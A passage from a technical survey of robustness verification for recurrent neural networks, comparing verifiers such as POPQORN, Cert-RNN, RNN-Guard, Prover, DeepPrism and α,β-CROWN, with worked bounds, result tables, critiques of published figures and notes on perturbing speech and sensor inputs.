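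In a plain network with one unit, a is the absolute recurrent weight times the slope of the line. The slope is never more than 1, so old error can grow only if the absolute weight is greater than 1. With many units, the errors of all units enter each pre-activation, so many small weights together can also make error grow. In an LSTM, each step multiplies error in the cell state by roughly the value of the forget gate. At a gate value of 0.9, about a third of an error remains after ten steps. Error in the hidden state passes through the recurrent weights instead, which can enlarge it.

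The model understates error growth in one respect, because the fresh error is not constant. Wider states widen the next pre-activation ranges, and straight lines fit the activation function less well over a wide range. For tanh, CROWN's two lines are about six times as far apart on the range from −1 to 1 as on the range from −0.5 to 0.5. The lines are also flatter over wider ranges, which damps the old error, but the fresh error can grow much faster. An error early in a sequence therefore does more harm than an equal error near the end. Lin and Hong make the same point about individual neurons, noting that a loose bound at step 1 passes through the recurrent weights before it reaches the output.

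### Longer sequences

The digit experiments by Ko and colleagues test this well because they cut the same image into 4, 7 or 14 frames. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε in every frame therefore allows the same set of altered images in each case, and only the network and the number of steps differ. The table gives averages for LSTMs with 32 units. The estimate is the statistical one, which has no guarantee.

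| Frames | Certified radius | Estimated smallest harmful perturbation | Perturbation found by attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0202 | 0.0765 | 0.2546 |
| 7 | 0.0165 | 0.0924 | 0.2635 |
| 14 | 0.0099 | 0.1220 | 0.3148 |

The certified radius halves between 4 and 14 frames, while the other two figures rise. The attack's perturbation is 13 times the certified radius with 4 frames and 32 times with 14. The simplest reading is that the bounds became looser, since the attack should have found smaller perturbations, not larger ones, if the networks had become more fragile. This is not conclusive, because gradient attacks may also work less well on long sequences.

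Plain networks with 32 units follow the same pattern, with certified radii of 0.0190, 0.0131 and 0.0083. The LSTMs have slightly larger radii at every length, although their gates add many more operations to bound. Gates therefore do not necessarily make a network harder to certify, at least at these lengths. Adding units made little difference, and at 4 frames the LSTM's certified radius was 0.0218 with both 64 and 128 units.

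Ryou and colleagues instead measured the share of images certified when every frame was perturbed by up to 0.01. For a single-layer LSTM with 32 units, using planes optimised for each input, the share fell from 91% with 4 frames to 63% with 7. With fixed planes, it fell from 89% to 56%. The networks were about equally accurate (96.1% and 96.5%), and each figure comes from 100 images.

The share of images certified at one fixed ε can exaggerate a modest change in the radius, because many images may have radii close to that ε. On a two-layer network with 4 frames, Prover with fixed planes certified 73% of images at ε = 0.010 but only 39% at 0.013. The figures from the two papers also can't be compared directly, because the networks were trained separately and the choice of rival classes may also differ. POPQORN's average radius with 7 frames was 0.0165, with a standard deviation of 0.0044,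 which suggests that it would certify most images at ε = 0.01, more than the 63% that Prover certified. But when both ran on the same network, Prover certified larger perturbations than POPQORN.

In that comparison, on ten images, optimising the planes raised Prover's time for a perturbation in the first frame from 65 to 348 seconds per image, while POPQORN took 2,160. Perturbations in later frames take less time because all states before the perturbed frame are fixed vectors and need no bounds.

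### Early frames and important words

In the same comparison, all three methods certified smaller radii for early frames than for late ones. Ryou and colleagues attribute this to accumulated error, since looseness at frame 1 passes through every later step, while looseness at frame 7 affects only the output layer.

Ko and colleagues had found a similar pattern and explained it differently. They gave an LSTM handwritten digits as sequences of pen movements and certified each movement separately. Later movements mostly had larger certified radii. They attributed this to the handwriting, since moving a point also shifts the points after it, so late points matter less to the overall shape.

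Both explanations imply smaller radii for early frames, so the radii alone are not enough to distinguish them. Some details suggest that the content of the input matters. For one digit "1", the first point had a relatively large radius, which would be unexpected if accumulated error were the cause. For one digit "4", the radii were small where the first stroke ends and the second begins. Attacking each frame separately would help, because loose bounds do not affect an attack. If the smallest successful perturbation were the same for early and late frames, the difference in certified radii would come from the verifier.

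Ko and colleagues also computed a certified radius for each word in questions that an LSTM classified by the type of answer expected. The three words with the smallest radii included "name" in a question about an entity and "mountain" in a question about a location. These results agree with intuition, but a ranking by certified radius can reflect a word's position in the sentence as well as its importance, which matters for anyone who uses the radii to explain a network.

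### Carrying a zonotope forward

A verifier can also keep the links between units while moving forward. Du, Ji and colleagues, in *Cert-RNN* (2021), enclose the possible states in a zonotope and push it through the network one operation at a time. Each quantity in the zonotope has the form

```
z  =  α₀ + α₁·e₁ + … + α_N·e_N        with every eᵢ between −1 and 1

range of z:   α₀ ± ( |α₁| + … + |α_N| )
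```

All quantities share the noise terms e₁, …, e_N, which lets the zonotope represent two units' dependence on the same input. The analysis starts with one noise term per perturbed input coordinate. Applying a weighted sum to the centre and the coefficients gives an exact result.

For tanh, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *RNN-Guard*, describe Cert-RNN's rule as follows. The method reads off the range from l to u, takes the slope k of the chord between its endpoints, and finds the closest parallel lines k·x + c above the curve and k·x + d below it. The output is then

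```
tanh(z)  →  k·α₀ + (c + d)/2  +  k·α₁·e₁ + … + k·α_N·e_N  +  (c − d)/2 · e_new
```

The new noise term covers the error of the two lines. Applied to the first example in this section, with x = 0.5·e₁, the rule gives

```
tanh(x)      →  0.462·e₁ + 0.014·e₂
tanh(0.8·x)  →  0.380·e₁ + 0.008·e₃
difference   →  0.082·e₁ + 0.014·e₂ − 0.008·e₃   ≤   0.104
```

Most of the dependence on e₁ cancels, and the bound is almost as good as the 0.1014 from linear bounds.

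For a gate product, Cert-RNN uses two planes instead of two lines. The planes must be parallel because a single new noise term has to cover the gap between them. Du and colleagues derive formulas for the planes case by case, depending on the ranges of the two variables, which avoids POPQORN's search by gradient descent.

Back-substitution would return exactly the same bounds as the zonotope if it used the same ranges and the same parallel lines, because in both methods the error at a unit enters the final bound multiplied by the absolute value of that unit's total effect on the output. Back-substitution can be more precise because its upper and lower lines may have different slopes, and because it can use different lines for each quantity it bounds. A zonotope fixes one pair of parallel lines per activation and uses that pair for every later bound.

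Cert-RNN's lines use the chord's slope, which does not always minimize the distance between them when the range crosses zero, although Zhang and colleagues state that this distance is the smallest possible. For tanh from −2 to 2, lines with the chord's slope are 0.565 apart, while CROWN's lines, which are also parallel there, are 0.398 apart.

A zonotope yields the ranges at every step without separate backward passes. The computation still grows quadratically with the number of steps, because each step adds noise terms that all later steps have to carry. An LSTM with 32 units that processes a 784-pixel image in seven frames accumulates 784 input terms and 672 terms from gate products by the end. Memory grows with the number of terms unless the verifier merges them. Zonotopes suit the ℓ∞ norm best, since independent noise terms describe a box exactly. The verifier would first have to enclose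 an ℓ₂ ball in a larger box, whereas the Hölder step handles either norm.

Du and colleagues report that, on handwritten digits, Cert-RNN's certified radius for a plain recurrent network with 32 units was on average 1.86 times POPQORN's. For an LSTM with 32 units, Cert-RNN took 2.66 minutes on average and POPQORN took 46.78. Cert-RNN was therefore about 18 times as fast, although the paper elsewhere gives a factor of 23.

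According to the paper, the radius is larger because POPQORN relies on interval arithmetic and so loses the correlation between variables. This does not fit POPQORN's derivation, which keeps a linear function of the frames all the way back to the input. Better planes for gate products cannot be the reason either, because a plain network has no such products. One possible reason is the final check, where POPQORN bounds the two scores separately and so discards their correlation, while a zonotope gives the range of their difference directly.

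### Combining zonotopes with intervals

The lines around tanh overshoot at the ends of a range, and so does a zonotope. For an input from −2 to 2, Cert-RNN's tanh rule allows outputs up to 1.25, although the true maximum is 0.964. Interval arithmetic gets the maximum right but forgets the links between units. Zhang and colleagues designed RNN-Guard to keep both descriptions. Its sets, called InterZonos, are the intersection of a main zonotope and a support box. At each activation, RNN-Guard

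1. computes the range of each unit in both descriptions and keeps the higher lower end and the lower upper end;
2. fits the parallel lines to this narrower range and applies them to the main zonotope;
3. builds a new support box from the values of the activation at the two ends of the range.

For σ(x)·tanh(y), the box runs from the smallest to the largest value of the product at the corners of the rectangle. A weighted sum acts on each description separately.

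The box cuts off impossible outputs. The narrower range also lets the lines fit the next activation more closely, which limits the growth of new error from step to step. A verifier that uses back-substitution instead of zonotopes could narrow its ranges in the same way.

The paper's printed formula for the tanh box contains a slip that matters when reimplementing the method. It uses the range of the input instead of applying tanh to the ends of that range. For an input between 1 and 2, it would give a box from 1 to 2, which contains none of the true outputs (0.76 to 0.96). The formula for the gate product is correct.

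Zhang and colleagues compared InterZonos with ordinary zonotopes on film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and on reviews from Yelp. Every word vector could change. The figures give the number of reviews each method certified as a percentage of all test reviews, including misclassified ones.

| Network | Films, zonotope | Films, InterZono | Yelp, zonotope | Yelp, InterZono |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 32 units | 6.80 | 14.81 | 15.67 | 27.37 |
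| LSTM, 64 units | 5.79 | 10.58 | 14.32 | 22.60 |
| GRU, 32 units | 17.38 | 17.83 | 21.69 | 22.07 |
| GRU, 64 units | 17.14 | 18.18 | 28.81 | 29.44 |

The running time was almost the same on the film reviews and 12% to 21% longer on Yelp. The gain was large for LSTMs and tiny for GRUs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of nonlinear functions in an LSTM, but an LSTM has five activations per unit and a GRU has three, which seems too small a difference to explain it fully. The LSTM's cell state may matter more, because it can leave the interval from −1 to 1. Its ranges can therefore become much wider than those of a GRU state, and the box helps most on wide ranges.

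The paper compares InterZonos only with zonotopes because, it says, no earlier verifier handled perturbations of all frames at once. But POPQORN's derivation covers this case, and its main digit experiment perturbs every frame, as does Prover's experiment on sequence length. In the later digit comparison by Lin, Chen and colleagues, Prover certified more images than RNN-Guard on all six LSTMs. This result favours back-substitution, although the two verifiers also fit their planes differently.

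It still matters whether one frame or all frames can change. If changing either of two frames lowers a margin of 1 by at most 0.6, the network withstands a change to either frame alone but may fail when both change.

### Training with the verifier, and a contradiction

Zhang and colleagues also used their bounds during training, by penalising the network for the worst output in the final set. For film reviews at ε = 0.03, this raised the certified percentage of an LSTM with 32 units from 0.41% to 65.29% and lowered its accuracy from 75.24% to 73.94%. One pass over the training data took almost an hour instead of nine seconds. Training with Cert-RNN took about four hours per pass and ran out of time or memory on several larger networks.

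A separate experiment casts doubt on these certificates. Zhang and colleagues attacked the trained networks with an automated tool that tries many combinations of attack methods. The table gives the results for film reviews at ε = 0.03.

| Network trained with RNN-Guard | Certified | Withstood the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, 32 units | 65.29% | 61.37% |
| LSTM, 32 units | 65.29% | 56.80% |
| GRU, 32 units | 64.58% | 57.94% |

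If a sound verifier has certified an input, no attack within the permitted range can succeed on it, so the right-hand column should never be lower than the middle one. Here it is lower for every network. For the LSTM, at least 8% of the reviews were apparently both certified and successfully attacked. The gap was larger for a plain network with 32 units on a set of online comments labelled as toxic or harmless, where 76.41% of the comments were certified but only 36.56% withstood the attack.

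The paper does not comment on this contradiction. The attack may have exceeded the permitted perturbation, the experiments may have used different networks or inputs, or the implementation may be unsound, for example if it contains the misprinted box formula. Intersecting the zonotope with a correctly computed box is valid, because both contain every true output. But until someone resolves the contradiction, the doubled certified percentage for LSTMs is weak evidence that InterZonos are tighter.

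## Tightening the bounds for one property

Minimizing the volume between a gate product and its bounding plane weights every point of the rectangle equally. A robustness proof depends only on the inputs where the score difference is smallest, so the minimum-volume plane can be the wrong choice, as the minimum-area lines were for a single sigmoid.

The two-unit LSTM step from Ryou and colleagues, where the second output should exceed the first for every x between −1.2 and 1.2, shows how this happens. Two lower planes for the second output, in terms of its output-gate pre-activation o and its cell state c, are

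```
flat plane:     0.04·o + 0.46·c + 0.01
steep plane:    0.13·o + 0.63·c − 0.17
```

In this step o ranges from 0.4 to 1.6 and c from 0.2275 to 0.767 (not the range printed in the paper). At the centre of that rectangle, the planes have heights of about 0.279 and 0.273, so volume hardly distinguishes them. Let D be the second output minus the first. Substituting back to the input, with the planes for all other products unchanged, gives these lower bounds on D:

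| Plane for the second output | Lower bound on D | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|
| flat | −0.036·x − 0.057 | −0.10, at x = 1.2 |
| steep | 0.038·x − 0.074 | −0.12, at x = −1.2 |
| half of each | 0.001·x − 0.066 | −0.07 |

(Ryou and colleagues get −0.11 for the flat plane because they round along the way.)

The average of the two planes gives a better bound than either plane alone. The flat plane does worst at one end of the input range and the steep plane at the other, so their slopes almost cancel in the average. A bound of −0.07 still doesn't prove the property, because the other three products in this step also contribute error.

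### Mixing five planes

Prover, the verifier by Ryou and colleagues, searches for such averages automatically. For each product it fits five lower planes and five upper planes. In each set, one plane uses sample points from the whole rectangle. Each of the other four uses points from the triangle on one side of a diagonal, so it fits especially well in that part of the rectangle. Prover then shifts every plane until it is valid on the whole rectangle.

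The bound it uses is a weighted average of the five candidates. If L₀ to L₄ are lower planes for a product f, and the weights λ₀ to λ₄ are not negative and add up to 1, then

```
f  =  λ₀·f + … + λ₄·f   ≥   λ₀·L₀ + … + λ₄·L₄
```

so every mixture is a valid lower plane. The argument needs each candidate to be valid everywhere. If a plane held only on its own triangle, the inequality could fail outside it.

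To keep the weights valid, Prover stores five unrestricted numbers μ₀ to μ₄ per plane and computes

```
λₖ  =  exp(μₖ) / ( exp(μ₀) + … + exp(μ₄) )
```

These weights are always positive and add up to 1. The lower bound on the score difference is then a function of the numbers μ for all products, and gradient descent adjusts these numbers together to raise the bound. Prover starts from random values between −1 and 1, takes at most 100 steps, and stops as soon as the bound is positive. It repeats this for each rival class with a fresh set of weights. For an LSTM with 32 units and seven frames, one set contains up to 6,720 weights.

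POPQORN also uses gradient descent, but its search has to find valid planes. In Prover, every intermediate set of weights gives a sound bound, so a poor search can only make the bound less precise. In the two-unit example, the descent gives the steep plane 69% of the weight for the second output. With mixtures for the other products as well, the lower bound on D rises to 0.01, which proves the claim. The true minimum is 0.10, but Prover can stop once the bound is positive.

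### Results for deeper networks

On an LSTM with 4 frames, 32 units and 2 layers, Prover certified 89% of digit images at ε = 0.013 with optimised mixtures, compared with 39% with fixed planes. The hidden states of each layer are the input frames of the next. The table shows the effect of adding layers at ε = 0.01, again with 4 frames and 32 units.

| Layers | Fixed planes | Optimised mixtures | Time with mixtures |
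|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 91% | 14.5 s |
| 2 | 73% | 92% | 29.1 s |
| 3 | 65% | 95% | 43.1 s |

From one layer to three, the certified share falls by 24 percentage points with fixed planes but rises from 91% to 95% with mixtures. Ryou and colleagues call the rise counter-intuitive and suggest that more layers give gradient descent more mixture weights to adjust. That may explain why the decline disappears. But the rise is only four images in a hundred, on networks trained separately, so it is weak evidence that deeper networks are easier to certify.

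Mixtures offset much less of the loss from longer sequences than of the loss from extra layers. The number of products can't be the reason, because the single-layer network with seven frames has 672, fewer than the 1,152 in the three-layer network with four frames. The extra weights also didn't help here the way they seem to have helped with extra layers.

### Finer divisions

Lin and colleagues used DeepPrism to test whether more than five candidates would work even better, on a digit LSTM with 4 frames, 32 units and 2 layers. They divided the rectangle in several ways, fitted planes for each part and optimised the mixture as in Prover.

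| Parts of the rectangle | Certified at ε = 0.014 | Certified at ε = 0.020 | Time at ε = 0.020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 triangles (first diagonal) | 68% | 18% | 14.5 s |
| 2 rectangles, side by side | 54% | 7% | 17.1 s |
| 2 rectangles, one above the other | 86% | 28% | 19.5 s |
| 4 triangles, as in Prover | 72% | 20% | 22.1 s |
| 4 rectangles | 93% | 54% | 21.7 s |
| 9 rectangles | 95% | 57% | 31.7 s |
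| 16 rectangles | 96% | 64% | 38.4 s |

Most of the improvement comes from the shape of the parts. Using four rectangles takes about as long as using four triangles but certifies 54% instead of 20%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to more even coverage of the whole rectangle. Another likely reason is that the triangles can produce duplicate planes. In the worked example from Ryou and colleagues, the whole rectangle and the four triangles produced only two different lower planes, so three of the five candidates were duplicates.

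For small perturbations, finer divisions take longer without certifying more. At ε = 0.005, every division certified 97%, but the time rose from 8 seconds with two triangles to 38 seconds with 16 rectangles. It would make sense for a verifier to start with few candidates and add more only if the proof failed.

The search also misses some proofs. With four rectangles, DeepPrism certified 95% at ε = 0.008 and 97% at ε = 0.011. Any image robust at the larger ε is also robust at the smaller one, so at least two images had proofs at ε = 0.008 that the search did not find. Differences of two or three points in the table therefore mean little.

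Lin and colleagues describe the planes for the parts as "piecewise", but the mixture is sound only if each plane is valid on the whole rectangle. Anyone reimplementing the method should check that each plane is.

Lin and colleagues also compared DeepPrism's planes with Prover's on a three-layer network when both verifiers used mixtures. DeepPrism was still slightly better, but the difference was no longer significant, whereas with one plane per side it had certified more than twice as many images. They explain that the division and the gradient descent weaken the effect of the original fit. The choice between volume and surface area as the criterion therefore matters much less when there is enough computing time for the optimisation.

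### Splitting a range

A mixture of planes is itself a plane, so its gap for gate products cannot be smaller than the minimum. Only narrowing the range of a factor lowers that minimum, and halving either factor's range halves it.

In branch and bound, a verifier narrows a range by splitting it, as exact verifiers do for ReLU neurons, and tries to prove the claim separately in each branch. If the proof fails in one branch, the verifier can split that branch again.

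Splitting the input range at zero makes the bounds on a ReLU exact, but the gain for tanh is modest. On the range from −2 to 2, CROWN's lines are 0.398 apart. After a split at zero, the chord and the midpoint tangent on each half are between 0.22 and 0.34 apart, with an average of 0.28. Halving each half again helps more, reducing the average gap to about 0.06. But splitting ten neurons into quarters this way would produce 4¹⁰ branches, about a million.

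Zero can also be a bad place to split. For tanh on the range from −0.5 to 3, the area between the best lower and upper line depends strongly on the split point:

| Split point | Total area between the lines |
|---|---|
| none | 2.04 |
| 0 | 1.23 |
| 1.25 (the middle) | 0.38 |
| about 1 (the best) | 0.31 |

Splitting at zero leaves the interval from 0 to 3 whole, although it contains most of the curve's bend. Zero has no special effect on the error of a smooth curve, so splitting there makes sense only for ReLU.

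### Ranking neurons by influence

Lin and Hong apply splitting to recurrent networks. Their program first computes POPQORN's bounds. If these don't prove the property, it chooses a few neurons to split. A neuron here means one hidden unit at one time step.

1. It lists all neurons whose pre-activation range crosses zero.
2. It ranks them by SHAP score, a measure of how much each one contributes to the score of the correct class. The program estimates the scores from gradients at randomly perturbed inputs.
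3. It keeps the top five and sorts them by time step, earliest first.
4. It splits the first neuron on the list that still crosses zero, recomputes the bounds for all later steps in both branches, and checks the claim in each.
5. If the claim is still unproved, it continues with the next neuron, up to a limit of 31 splits. This is the number of splits in a full binary tree of depth five.

Early steps come first because a tighter state at step 1 narrows every later range, whereas a split at the last step affects only the output bound. An earlier split may also stop a listed neuron's range from crossing zero, so that neuron no longer needs its own split.

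The program ranks neurons by SHAP score, which measures a neuron's influence on the output, not the looseness of its bounds, so it may split an influential neuron that has hardly any error to remove. The first step also skips every neuron whose range does not cross zero. This is safe for ReLU, whose bounds are exact on such a range, but the bounds on tanh from 0.5 to 3 still have an average gap of about 0.21.

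The pseudocode also differs from the description in the text, where only branches that fail are refined. The pseudocode splits both branches again if either fails, and reports failure at the depth limit even for a branch it has already proved. This is sound, but it would fail to prove some properties that the text's version can prove, so an implementation should follow the text.

#### Results on plain networks

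Lin and Hong tested plain recurrent networks on CIFAR-10 photographs, cut into 8 to 32 frames, and on handwritten digits recorded as 30 to 45 pen movements. Each frame could change by up to ε in the ℓ₂ norm. They raised ε from 0.005 in steps of 0.001 until the unrefined bounds first failed, then tried splitting at that ε. The table shows how many of 50 samples the splits recovered in configurations where the unrefined bounds eventually failed on all 50.

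| Data and frames | tanh, 16 units | tanh, 64 units | ReLU, 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 | 35 | 30 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10, 12 | 34 | 15 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10, 24 | 21 | 11 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| Pen movements, 30 | 30 | 9 | 10 |
| Pen movements, 35 | 21 | 4 | 6 |
| Pen movements, 40 | 22 | 2 | 7 |
| Pen movements, 45 | 16 | 6 | 3 |

Recovery falls as the sequence length and the number of units increase, because five neurons then account for a smaller part of the total error. The criterion for success is also weak, since a recovered sample gained at least one step of 0.001 in ε, but the experiment doesn't show whether it gained more. If the unrefined bounds reached 0.030, for example, success at 0.031 is an improvement of 3%.

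Splitting was slower than using the unrefined bounds in every configuration, and it took longer for tanh than for ReLU. After splitting a tanh neuron, the program has to fit new bounding lines in each branch, which a split ReLU doesn't need. Computing the SHAP scores took longer for longer sequences but happens only once per sample, so most of the time was spent on the branches. The tanh networks were split at zero, and a better split point might have allowed more samples to be verified.

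#### Small LSTMs

Lin and Hong also tested LSTMs on digit images, splitting sigmoid and tanh ranges at the point that minimises the total area between the lines in the two parts. They argue that this can never loosen the bounds, because leaving the range whole is one of the options. The argument holds for the area, but it doesn't guarantee a better bound on the scores, since lines with a smaller area can give a worse proof.

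For LSTMs with 32 units, the results were:

| Frames | Samples where the unrefined bounds failed | Recovered by splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 14 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 |
| 4 | 50 | 18 |
| 7 | 50 | 8 |

Lin and Hong describe the number of recovered samples as rising to a peak at two frames and then falling. It rises at first because there are more failures to recover. But the share of failures recovered falls at every step in this table, from 88% to 16%, because each additional frame adds several activations and products per unit while the number of splits stays fixed.

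### Branch and bound on any operation

Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) present a more general method, GenBaB, in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*. It is part of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that extends CROWN's linear bounds to arbitrary networks and runs on graphics processors.

Before splitting anything, α,β-CROWN optimises its bounds, much as Prover does. It bounds the two factors s and t of a gate product separately. The lower bound on s·t that uses the lowest values of both factors has a counterpart that uses their highest values, s₂ and t₂:

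```
s·t  ≥  s₂·t + t₂·s − s₂·t₂
```

The two planes have the same height at the centre and both minimise the volume, so no local criterion of that kind can distinguish them. α,β-CROWN mixes them with weights α and 1 − α and adjusts α by gradient ascent on the final bound. It also optimises the tangent points of sigmoid and tanh. The "α" in its name refers to this optimisation.

If the optimised bounds fail to prove the property, GenBaB splits the problem into branches and keeps a pool of those not yet proved. It repeatedly takes some branches from the pool, splits each at one quantity, and bounds the resulting parts. It discards the parts it proves and returns the others to the pool. The verification succeeds when the pool is empty and fails if time runs out first.

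#### Using the split as a constraint

Narrowing a range lets the verifier fit closer lines, but the final bound still ranges over all inputs, including those that belong to the other branch. α,β-CROWN uses the split as a constraint as well. In the branch where a pre-activation a is at least p, the term β·(a − p) is never negative for any β ≥ 0, so

```
D  ≥  D − β·(a − p)
```

The verifier computes a lower bound on the right-hand side over all inputs and chooses β to make that bound as high as possible. For example, suppose D = a, with a between −1 and 1, and the branch is a ≥ 0. Without the constraint, minimising D over all inputs gives −1. With β = 1, the right-hand side is a − a = 0, which is the exact minimum of D in this branch.

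#### Where to split

GenBaB chooses the split point that minimises the total area, or volume, between the bounds in the two parts, a criterion that Lin and Hong later adopted. Computing this point during a proof would be slow, so GenBaB finds the best point beforehand for each range in a grid of possible ranges and stores the results in a table. During a proof, it looks up the nearest range, and it splits in the middle if the table gives no valid point. For an LSTM, the preparation takes 761 seconds and is done once per network.

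In an LSTM, the cell state feeds both the tanh in the current hidden state and the product with the forget gate at the next step. Splitting the cell state's range changes the bounds on both operations, so GenBaB refines the rule for gated networks by minimising the sum of the two errors.

#### What to split

To choose a quantity, GenBaB estimates how much each possible split would raise the final bound. A full back-substitution for every candidate would take too long. Instead, it

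1. fits new bounds, for each part of the range, to the operations that directly use the candidate quantity a;
2. works out the resulting bound on D as a multiple of a plus a constant;
3. replaces a by its own linear bounds in terms of the input frames, which it saved from the first pass, and minimises over the allowed perturbations.

The third step skips all earlier layers or time steps. The estimate measures the improvement in the bound itself, unlike a SHAP score, so a quantity with tight bounds gets a low priority no matter how influential it is.

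Shi and colleagues measured how much each part of the method contributes, using feed-forward networks trained on CIFAR-10. On a tanh network with four layers of 100 neurons, α,β-CROWN proved 25 of 100 hard cases without splitting. Splitting in the middle, with a selection rule adapted from ReLU verifiers, proved 34. The new selection rule raised this to 48, and adding the table of split points raised it to 49. The table added at most one case on each of the six sigmoid and tanh networks. For S-shaped activations, choosing which quantity to split therefore matters much more than choosing the exact split point, as long as the default point is the middle and not zero.

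#### Results on LSTMs

Shi and colleagues compared the method with Prover on three LSTMs, limiting each proof to 300 seconds. The last column counts the images on which an attack found no counterexample, so no sound verifier should be able to verify more images than that.

| Network | Prover | α,β-CROWN without splitting | With GenBaB | Withstood the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 7 frames, 32 units | 63 | 82 | 84 | 98 |
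| CIFAR-10, 4 frames, 32 units | 8 | 16 | 20 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 frames, 64 units | 3 | 9 | 14 | 100 |

The figures are out of 100 images. The digit network is the seven-frame LSTM from Prover's experiments, tested at ε = 0.01. The CIFAR-10 networks were trained adversarially and tested at ε = 1/255. Shi and colleagues removed the CIFAR-10 images on which an attack succeeded and those that plain CROWN could already certify, so the low numbers cover only hard cases.

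On the digits, α,β-CROWN without splitting verified 19 more images than Prover, and splitting added two more. The first gain is surprising at first, since Prover fits planes to each product as a whole while α,β-CROWN bounds the factors separately. α,β-CROWN may do better because it can optimise the ranges at earlier steps together with the final bound, while Prover computes its candidate planes once and then only changes their weights. If so, the result agrees with DeepPrism's finding that what the verifier optimises matters more than how well each plane fits on its own.

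Splitting helped far more on a small vision transformer with one layer and three attention heads, where it raised the number of proofs from 1 to 49 out of the 67 images that withstood the attack. Shi and colleagues do not explain why LSTMs benefit so little. A plausible reason is that the error in an LSTM is spread over hundreds of activations and products at successive steps, so removing part of it at one place changes the final bound only slightly. Fourteen of the digit images still have neither a proof nor a counterexample.

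The last column is also a useful check on soundness. Shi and colleagues note that a published result for the verifier Marabou lists 96 of 100 images as certified on a feed-forward sigmoid network, although an attack breaks 8 of the 100. Either at least four of those certificates are wrong, or the two experiments differed in some way.

### Which tools accept gated networks

In 2026, α,β-CROWN is the general verifier with the clearest evidence of LSTM support, because published experiments cover it. It should also be able to bound an unrolled GRU, which uses the same operations (weighted sums, sigmoid, tanh and products), but Shi and colleagues tested no GRUs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists recurrent networks among the architectures supported by two other general tools, NNV and PyRAT, but its descriptions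 of these tools do not name LSTMs or GRUs. NNV uses star sets, and PyRAT uses zonotopes with protection against rounding errors.

The specialised verifiers are research code. Prover and DeepPrism, both publicly available, handle LSTMs. Ryou and colleagues say that Prover would be easy to extend to GRUs, and Lin and Hong list GRUs as future work for DeepPrism. RNN-Guard has been applied to GRUs, which is unusual among the verifiers with results in this field.

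The annual competition VNN-COMP compares verifiers on common problems and equally priced hardware. Its 2025 edition ranked seven tools on 25 sets of problems, and α,β-CROWN came first. None of the sets uses a recurrent network. In the two sets from applications where one might expect an LSTM, the networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components from sensor data are convolutional, and the sentence classifiers are small fully connected ReLU networks.

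A proposed set of problems needed only one vote from the participating teams to count towards the scores, and Kaulen and colleagues report that every set received at least one. Recurrent networks were therefore missing because nobody had submitted a set with them, not because a vote excluded them. VNN-COMP (2026) scheduled the next edition for July 24–25, 2026, in Lisbon, again with a period for submitting problems.

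Without such a benchmark, developers compare their own verifiers for gated networks with rival tools, choosing the networks and running all the programs themselves. The competition would also test the certificates more strictly. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, and when two tools disagree, a valid counterexample settles which is right. Under that rule, a result like RNN-Guard's, where fewer reviews withstood an attack than the verifier had certified, would have to be resolved.

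## What is perturbed in speech, text and sensor sequences

A proof covers only the input changes specified in the claim. In a sequence, those changes may affect one frame, every frame, the raw signal from which the frames are computed, or whole words.

### One frame, every frame or a shared error

A single-frame proof suits an isolated fault, such as a click in a recording or one bad sensor reading. One proof per frame covers such a fault at any position, but several faults in the same input require a proof that lets all frames change together. Ryou and colleagues consider it more natural to let an adversary change the whole input, and tested single frames mainly to match POPQORN's experiments.

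The all-frame ℓ∞ range can be far larger than the fault it is meant to represent. A badly calibrated accelerometer shifts every reading by the same amount, but the range also includes sequences whose errors jump between +ε and −ε from one reading to the next. A verifier can describe the calibration error exactly by treating the offset v as the input and computing x′ₜ = xₜ + v before the network. The proof then has to cover one variable per sensor axis instead of one per reading.

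Many verifiers take a single fixed-length input vector with lower and upper bounds on each coordinate. Unrolling a recurrent network that receives an input at each step gives every frame its own variables and its own perturbation limit. Concatenating the frames into one long vector is enough for ℓ∞ perturbations, but coordinate bounds alone cannot describe a separate Euclidean ball for each frame. Verifying changes to a raw signal requires including the preprocessing in the network. Inserting a word lengthens the sequence, so it requires a different unrolled network.

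*STR-Cert* (2024) verifies networks that read the text in a photograph. The perturbed input is an ordinary image, but the output is recurrent, with an LSTM predicting the characters one after another. As ε grew, the certified share fell faster for the LSTM models than for a vision transformer that predicts all characters at once. *STR-Cert* attributes this to unrolling, since longer text makes the network deeper and more error accumulates.

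### From the sound wave to the LSTM

Speech classifiers usually read a table of frequencies computed from the sound wave. Changing the table directly could produce values that no recording would give. Prover, the verifier by Ryou and colleagues, therefore lets every sample of the wave vary and carries the bounds through the preprocessing:

1. Pre-emphasis subtracts 0.97 times the previous sample from each sample, which evens out the strength of low and high frequencies. A Hamming window, a bell-shaped curve, then scales down the samples near the edges of each frame.
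2. A Fourier transform splits the frame into frequencies, with a real and an imaginary part for each. The sum of their squares is the energy at that frequency.
3. Mel filters, which imitate human hearing, add up the energies in bands of neighbouring frequencies.
4. A logarithm compresses the energy of each band.

Most of this consists of weighted sums, which Ryou and colleagues combine into two matrices:

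```
Y = S·M₁        pre-emphasis, window, Fourier transform
Θ = Y ⊙ Y       squares
E = Θ·M₂        real plus imaginary part, Mel filters
X = log E       input frames of the network
```

Bounds pass through M₁ and M₂ without loss, so only the square and the logarithm need approximation. The frames X then go through a ReLU layer and into the LSTM.

#### The square

For y between l and u, the upper line is the chord and the lower line is the tangent at the midpoint:

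```
(l + u)·y − (l + u)²/4   ≤   y²   ≤   (l + u)·y − l·u
```

The lower line can fall below zero even though a square is never negative. For y from 1 to 4, the line is 5y − 6.25, which equals −1.25 at y = 1. The computed lower limit on a band's energy could then be negative, and the logarithm is undefined for negative numbers.

In such cases, Prover uses a different tangent, which equals a small positive number δ = 10⁻⁵ at the end of the range nearest zero. For the range from 1 to 4, this is almost exactly 4y − 4. The average distance between the two lines rises only from 2.25 to 2.5. (For negative ranges, the paper's printed condition u ≤ −δ should presumably be u ≤ −√δ, because the formula otherwise takes the square root of a negative number for some values of u.)

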